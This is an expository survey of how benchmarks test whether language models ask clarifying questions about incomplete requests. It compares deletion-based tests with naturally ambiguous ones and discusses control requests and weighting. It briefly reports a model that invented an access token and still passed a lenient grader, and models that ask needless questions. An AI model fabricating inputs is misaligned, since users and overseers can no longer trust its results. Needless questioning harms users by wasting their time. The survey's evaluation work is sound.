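If a test contains only incomplete requests, a model that asks a question every time gets a perfect score for noticing gaps. Adding *control requests*, which are complete, makes it possible to detect such a model. The simplest control is the original question, before the parameter was removed. A model that responds to "Which brand did best in 2023?" by asking "By which measure?" should be able to answer the question "Which brand had the highest total revenue in 2023?" without asking anything.

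Dutta and colleagues measured how telling a model to ask questions changes its behavior. Their simulated user corrects wrong assumptions and answers relevant questions. They counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question counts more when fewer gaps remain. The table shows the averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AMBROSIA. A "clean" conversation has none of the three faults.

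| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17% |
| Detailed advice on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 45% |

The simple instruction to ask prevented more than half of the wrong assumptions but led to many pointless questions. Chart requests were an exception, because there it raised the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%. The detailed advice, which Dutta and colleagues developed from 600 sample conversations, gave the most clean conversations on all three of their benchmarks.

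However, every request in these benchmarks is ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the detailed advice makes a model question a complete request. Dutta and colleagues list faults that testers could look for. Models asked whether to use a sum, an average or a count when the request already implied one, offered filters that nobody wanted, and asked for confirmation of something they had understood correctly. A model would commit the first fault if it responded to the dealer's complete question with "Should I add up the revenue or average it?"

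The study by Zhao and colleagues uses the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks with tools over several messages. The study includes 200 complete conversations and another 200 that lack a required parameter at one point. The table compares xLAM-2-8b, a small open model trained to use tools, with two OpenAI models.

| Model | Asked when a parameter was missing | Passed with the parameter missing | Used a tool in complete conversations | Passed complete conversations |
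|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5% | 65.5% | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 41.5% | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41% | 100% | 53% |

When conversations are complete, the three models look equally likely to act, and a model that never asks questions would look the same. The models differ when a parameter is missing, but the benchmark's pass rate doesn't show this, because the user supplies the parameter in the next message whether or not the model has asked for it, and the grader skips the message that lacks it. In one example, the model made up an access token, received the missing information in the next message, and still passed.

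The complete conversations in this study only partly control for needless questions. Zhao and colleagues give credit if the right kind of action occurs anywhere in a conversation, so a model that asks three pointless questions and then uses a tool still gets full marks. By the same rule, a question about something else may count as asking for the missing parameter. A control for needless questions has to count the questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) does this by reporting both the share of vague tasks on which the model asks and the share of clear tasks on which it answers directly.

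The specific requests in the sets of Xu and colleagues are also closely matched controls, because they differ from the open request in only one phrase. Each of the four models wrongly treated the settled choice as open in at most one of 204 responses. The models also offered alternatives on other points in 4 to 20 of the 204 responses, but the false-alarm score doesn't count these. When the two-step system had to list possible readings first, it found more than one reading for 10% to 14% of the specific requests.

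Some questions that look needless may be justified. Pu and colleagues have a grader flag any question about information that was not removed from the task, which also penalizes a model for finding a gap the tester overlooked. Someone should therefore read models' questions about control requests before counting them as mistakes.

Whether asking saves time also depends on how many requests are incomplete. Suppose a model asks a question on 90% of incomplete requests and 20% of complete ones, and that, as before, a question takes two minutes and a silent guess takes four. Each useful question then saves two minutes, and each needless one wastes two. If half of 100 requests are incomplete, the model asks 45 useful questions and 10 needless ones, for a net saving of 70 minutes. If only 10 of the 100 are incomplete, it asks 9 useful questions and 18 needless ones, for a net loss of 18 minutes.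 A test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete requests could favor a model that wastes its users' time. To avoid this, the tester can report the two rates separately and weight them by the share of users' real requests that are incomplete.

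## How deleted-parameter questions compare with incomplete questions people write

Weighting a model's scores by the share of real requests that are incomplete works only if the incomplete requests in the test resemble the ones users write. Gomm and colleagues cite studies of deployed text-to-SQL systems that found that a large share of queries were ambiguous. But an ambiguous query from a user may look quite different from a complete query with a detail removed.

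### The case against deletion

Deleting a parameter leaves a single gap, which the tester chose and can name. A dealer who types "Which brand did best in 2023?" may have left out the measure because it seemed too obvious to state. Or the dealer may never have noticed that the top brand by revenue differs from the top brand by units, and so doesn't yet mean either.

An undecided dealer probably gains most from seeing both figures, because the dealer has no basis for choosing a measure if asked. A simulated user that has the deleted words can't be undecided. Gomm and colleagues similarly complain that most researchers studying ambiguous data questions try to uncover a single hidden intent and don't ask why users leave things out. The BIRD question about male patients who stayed out of hospital may have no single intent behind it. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that one reading suits someone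 studying the hospital's workload and the other suits someone who wants the number of patients, but whoever wrote the question may not have thought about the difference.

Deletion can also leave broken grammar that reveals a word is missing, as in the Text2Analysis question "What will be for different categories and models of cars in 2012?" Someone who forgot to name the column would more likely write "How will the different car models do in 2012?", where the verb "do" keeps the sentence grammatical. A tester can check for this by showing a model the questions without their tables and asking whether a word is missing. If the model flags the shortened questions nearly as often without the tables as with them, it may be reacting to the grammar.

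### Gaps that nobody planted

Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, give some evidence of what unplanned gaps in questions look like. They trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, to write SQL and tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, each with 498 questions. Experts had corrected the questions, their accompanying notes and the reference queries in the first version, but only the reference queries in the second. The model got 94% right on the first and 93% on the second, about the same as people score on BIRD's own test set.

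Zhu and colleagues then read the most common wrong query for each question the model still failed. This gave 64 cases from 43 distinct questions, since many questions failed in both versions. They attributed 20 cases to the model and the other 44 to the question, because in those 44 the model had followed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference.

| What the question left open | Cases | Example |
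|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | 20 | "List the recorded lap time": as a readable time or in milliseconds? |
| Scope of an aggregation or filter | 15 | "Single-bonded molecules": are all the bonds single, or at least one? |
| Which entity, column or value | 9 | "Fresno schools": in the city of Fresno or the county? |

Most of these gaps are unlike the ones in Text2Analysis. Only the nine cases in the last row resemble a deleted column, and even those questions contain a word that fits two columns or values. Many of the gaps about the output's form would do a user little harm, because someone who gets a lap time in milliseconds can convert it. The gaps about scope are more serious, because a chemist who wants molecules with only single bonds would get a list that includes many others, with no sign that it is wrong.

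Twenty of the 44 cases come from the version whose questions experts had already corrected. So at least 4% of those 498 supposedly complete questions still had a gap that changed the graded result. If a tester used these questions as control requests, a model would lose points for asking a sensible question about one of the gaps.

The true share is probably higher, because this count includes a question only if the model's reading differed from the reference. Zhu and colleagues had trained the model on about 2,500 corrected questions from BIRD's training set, so it had likely learned many of the annotators' habits and guessed as they did. But two of the paper's authors decided by discussion which readings were reasonable, and a stricter reader might attribute more of the differences to model error.

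### Generated questions and hand-written ones

*SQUAB* (Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, 2025) tests whether generated questions can stand in for hand-written ones. Its program, also called SQUAB, makes ambiguous questions for any table without deleting anything. Given a table of airline baggage rules, the program finds two columns with similar meanings, one for weight and one for the number of pieces. A language model supplies a phrase that covers both, such as "baggage limit". The program then fills in the same SQL template once for each column, and a language model writes a question that fits both queries: "What is the maximum baggage limit for each airline?"

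SQUAB also makes questions with ambiguous grammar. In "List hotels and pods priced at 200", for example, the price may apply to both or only to the pods. Another of its published questions reads "List the Player every Team support", so methods other than deletion can also produce odd wording.

The hand-written questions came from AMBROSIA, for which people wrote deliberately ambiguous questions. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of deliberate ambiguity and includes no questions from real users. Four models from 2024 had to return a query for every reading of a question. The F1 score combines the share of a model's queries that match a reading with the share of readings that the model found. The table gives the average for the four models.

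| Kind of ambiguity | Hand-written | Generated | Agreement on ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of words such as "every" | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| What a phrase applies to | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Which column | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1. Four models make only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that the tests disagree on one pair. Two random rankings of four models agree at least that well one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders), so the result for columns is weak evidence. Ambiguity about columns is also the kind most similar to a deleted column.

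The generated questions were easier than the hand-written ones for both kinds of grammatical ambiguity but harder for columns, so no single correction would convert scores on one set into scores on the other.

Changing the tables affected the models' ranking more than changing who wrote the questions. Papicchio and colleagues also ran SQUAB on tables from a real company database. For ambiguity about columns, three of the six pairs of models ranked in the opposite order from their order on SQUAB's questions about AMBROSIA's tables, which gives a τ of 0. Some of these swaps may be chance, because the models' scores were close, but a tester with a limited budget may learn more by using the company's own tables than by having people rewrite the questions.

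Generating questions is cheap. Papicchio and colleagues spent $4.53 on 713 generated questions and estimate the cost of 698 hand-written ones at $1,105. An expert at a company rated 46 of 54 ambiguous questions from SQUAB as highly natural. But this was one person's opinion, and the study had no questions from the company's staff for comparison.

### Shortened software reports and naturally incomplete ones

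The best evidence for a comparison with text that people wrote for their own purposes comes from software repair. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, a code-sharing site, that reviewers had already judged complete enough to act on. GPT-4o then shortened each one, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out what an agent would need to solve it. On average, about 8.5% of the named items in a report remained.

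The researchers compared these shortened reports with others from the same collection that reviewers had marked as incomplete. The naturally incomplete reports more often contained code, error messages, steps for reproducing the problem, links and half-finished sentences. One of them names the functions involved and the command that triggers the fault, but leaves out other information. No feature was more common in the shortened reports. Some natural reports are just as bare, however, including one that contains little more than "Implementation of ASCII printing for Singularity Functions is needed."

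People who leave something out often give plenty of other detail. That probably makes the gap harder to notice, since the request looks thorough, but easier to fill, since the other details contain clues. A test with heavily shortened requests could therefore overstate both how well a model notices gaps and how much harm the gaps do.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared only the text of the reports and did not run any models on the naturally incomplete ones, because those have no complete version. Without one, nobody could tell whether a model that did better after asking a question had obtained the missing information or had benefited in some other way.

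Most of the models tested did badly at telling the shortened reports from the originals, even though the difference was obvious. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time when told that asking was critical to success. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, it asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, whatever the instructions.

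In the part of the study that measured solved tasks, the agent that received the full report also received hints from the developers' discussion of it. The drop in solved tasks from the full version to the short one therefore includes any effect of losing those hints. Leaving the hints out of both versions would have isolated the effect of shortening the report.

### PrepBench: writing the complete version afterwards

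Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrepBench*, work in the opposite direction. They take requests that are ambiguous as found and derive complete versions from them. The requests come from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for people learning Tableau Prep, a program for cleaning and combining tables. Each exercise describes a scenario and the steps to take, and supplies the input tables and the correct output. PrepBench turns 306 of these exercises into test tasks in four steps:

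1. **Recover the program.** An AI agent writes code, compares its result with the published output and revises the code until the two match. This worked for 57% of the tasks, and people debugged the rest.
2. **Rewrite the request.** GPT-5.1 clarifies the ambiguous parts of the request, with the finished program as a guide.
3. **Test the rewrite.** GPT-5.1-Codex writes new code from the rewritten request and the input tables alone. If the output is wrong, a person works out whether the cause was remaining ambiguity, messy data or poor coding, and revises the request only for ambiguity.
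4. **Record each gap.** A list pairs every ambiguous phrase with its clarified wording and the relevant piece of code. People review the entries.

In the paper's example, a request to "deduplicate attendee records" omits which record to keep, and the clarified version specifies the latest. A simulated user provides such details when the tested model asks about them.

Some tasks have as many as 18 ambiguities. Nearly half of the ambiguities (48.5%) concern how an operation should treat awkward cases. For example, if a shop charges $5 to ship fragile items and $3 to ship orders of $100 or more, shipping a fragile order worth $150 could cost $5, $3 or $8. Another 34.7% involve undefined concepts, such as "high-value customers" or an average that could be weighted or unweighted. Only 16.8% concern which data to use, including 8.6% where a word could refer to more than one column or value in a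 table.

GPT-5.1-Codex solved about 30% of the tasks from the original requests, 55% when it could ask questions and 85% from the clarified requests. All ten models tested, none newer than 2025, scored 27 to 56 points higher with the clarified requests. Ambiguity that arose without any deletion can therefore lower scores as much as ambiguity created by deleting a parameter.

GPT-5.1-Codex, the model with the 56-point gain, had an advantage. Xu and colleagues accepted a rewritten request immediately if GPT-5.1-Codex could solve the task from it, so part of the model's high score on those requests comes from how they were selected. It led the next-best model, Gemini 3 Flash, by more than 10 points on the rewritten requests, but by less than 2 on the original requests with questions allowed. It may also be better at coding from clear instructions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method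 could favor models related to those used to build the benchmark. They also note that a correct output doesn't prove that a rewritten request is complete, since the model may have guessed whatever was still missing.

The original requests also differ somewhat from what an assistant's users would type. They are teaching exercises published with the correct output, so an author can leave out how to format a quarter, for instance, because a learner can look at the output file. The tested model doesn't have that file. Some of these ambiguities may therefore come from how the exercises were published, not from habits that a dealer or an accountant would share.

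### What each direction controls and what it costs

A tester can start from complete requests, as Text2Analysis does, or from ambiguous ones, as PrepBench does. A tester can also collect incomplete requests and use them unchanged.

| | Delete a detail | Clarify an ambiguous request | Use incomplete requests unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who made the gap** | The tester | The author of the request | The author of the request |
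| **Complete version** | Yes, and it can differ by one detail | Yes, but it often differs by many | No |
| **Intended answer** | Known from the start | Recovered from a published solution | Unknown unless someone asks the author |
| **Main expense** | Checking that the gap is real | Recovering the program and finding every gap | Reaching the authors |
| **Main risk** | Unnatural gaps | A gap that the rewrite misses | Misjudging what the author meant |

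PrepBench's approach takes a lot of work because somebody must discover what is missing. The agent failed to recover the program for about 130 of the 306 tasks, even when given the correct output, and people had to finish the work. In a deletion test, the tester knows from the start what is missing and spends the effort on checking each gap.

The number of gaps also limits what PrepBench can measure. Xu and colleagues report how much GPT-5.1-Codex gained from clarification on tasks with each of seven kinds of ambiguity, and the gains all fall between 54 and 64 points. You would expect similar gains if most tasks contain several kinds of ambiguity, because each task then counts toward several of the seven figures. The differences between these overlapping groups are too small to establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that concepts and conflicting rules matter more than references to columns.

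A tester could use the list of phrases to avoid this problem. Starting from the clarified request, the tester would put back one ambiguous phrase at a time, such as "deduplicate attendee records" without the rule about the latest record. Each version would be missing only one detail, and its ambiguous wording would come from an exercise author rather than the tester. This would combine the main strengths of both directions, but it would require running many more versions of each task.

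### Why matched pairs are worth some realism

The main advantage of deletion is that testers have the same request with and without the detail. The drop in a model's accuracy from the complete requests to the shortened ones is the loss from the deletion, apart from chance and any side effects of the new wording. Naturally incomplete requests come with no complete version for comparison, so low accuracy on them could mean that the missing details matter or that the tasks are hard.

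Reading a request carefully doesn't show whether a model failed because a detail was missing or for some other reason. In a trial run, Zhu and colleagues examined 33 failures of an earlier version of their model. In 8 of them, the model ignored a note that came with the question and gave the needed detail. One question asked for the percentage of sodium-free recipes, and the note defined sodium-free as zero sodium, but the model counted every recipe with less than 5. Without the note, a reader would naturally have blamed the missing definition, even though supplying it didn't prevent the mistake. A matched pair reveals this kind of error because the model fails the complete request too.

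Deleting a parameter also gives the tester a known answer, because they can at least say what the complete request meant and check whether the model recovered it. This is harder with an incomplete question that someone wrote. Suppose a tester finds "Which brand did best?" in last year's log. The assistant replied "A", and the dealer logged off. The dealer may have been satisfied, given up, or ordered the wrong stock. Asking the dealer now might produce an answer, but the question could lead them to choose a measure they hadn't considered at the time.

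A deleted parameter can leave an unrealistic gap even when its effect is measured precisely. A tester can measure exactly how much worse a model does when a request lacks its y-axis column and still learn nothing about how it handles an order that matches two pricing rules. But natural questions can't simply replace deletions, because a tester can't use them to measure the effect of a missing detail unless someone supplies the complete version.

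### From a test score to everyday use

Suppose a model notices 90% of the gaps in a deletion test that removes only columns and aggregations. To estimate how many gaps it would notice in use, we need to know what share of users' gaps are of those two kinds. Call this share *s* and the model's rate on the test *r*. If the model notices the same proportion of such gaps in use, its overall rate lies between

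*s* × *r* and *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*)

The lower limit assumes the assistant misses every other kind of gap, and the upper limit assumes it notices them all. In PrepBench, the two categories closest to deleted parameters are words that could refer to more than one column or value (8.6%) and unclear calculations over groups of rows (10.7%), which together make *s* about 0.19. With *r* at 0.9, the overall rate could then be anywhere from 17% to 98%. Cleaning tables differs from asking questions about them, so a dealer's requests would have a different mix of gaps. But unless deleted parameters account for most of the gaps in use, a high score on them is weak evidence about the overall rate.

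The calculation also assumes that a gap is as easy to notice in a user's request as in the test, which is doubtful if the deletion damaged the grammar. A low score can therefore be more informative than a high one. A model that reacts to "What will be for different categories and models of cars in 2012?" may have noticed only the broken grammar, while a model that doesn't react is unlikely to do so when the same gap is in a fluent sentence. However, a low score doesn't show that users would get wrong answers, because their requests may contain other details that point to the right column.

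Comparisons on the same questions should carry over better than absolute rates. If a new instruction makes a model ask about deleted columns twice as often without asking more about complete requests, it will probably also help when users forget to name a column, though how much is harder to say. The SQUAB results suggest that a ranking of models can stay the same when the question writer changes, but they also give a reason to repeat the comparison on the tables the assistant will work with.

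Deletion tests cannot show how often users leave details out, whether they would know the answer to a clarification question, or how they would react to being asked. A company could find out by interviewing a sample of its staff shortly after they type their requests, asking what they meant, and writing down the complete versions. This would pair each naturally incomplete request with a complete one. However, the process is slow, and some people will decide what they want only during the interview. If 40 of 200 requests turned out to be incomplete, the share of gaps that a model detected would have a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank similar models, but precise enough to show whether a model that detects 90% of deleted columns also detects close to 90% of the gaps its users leave.
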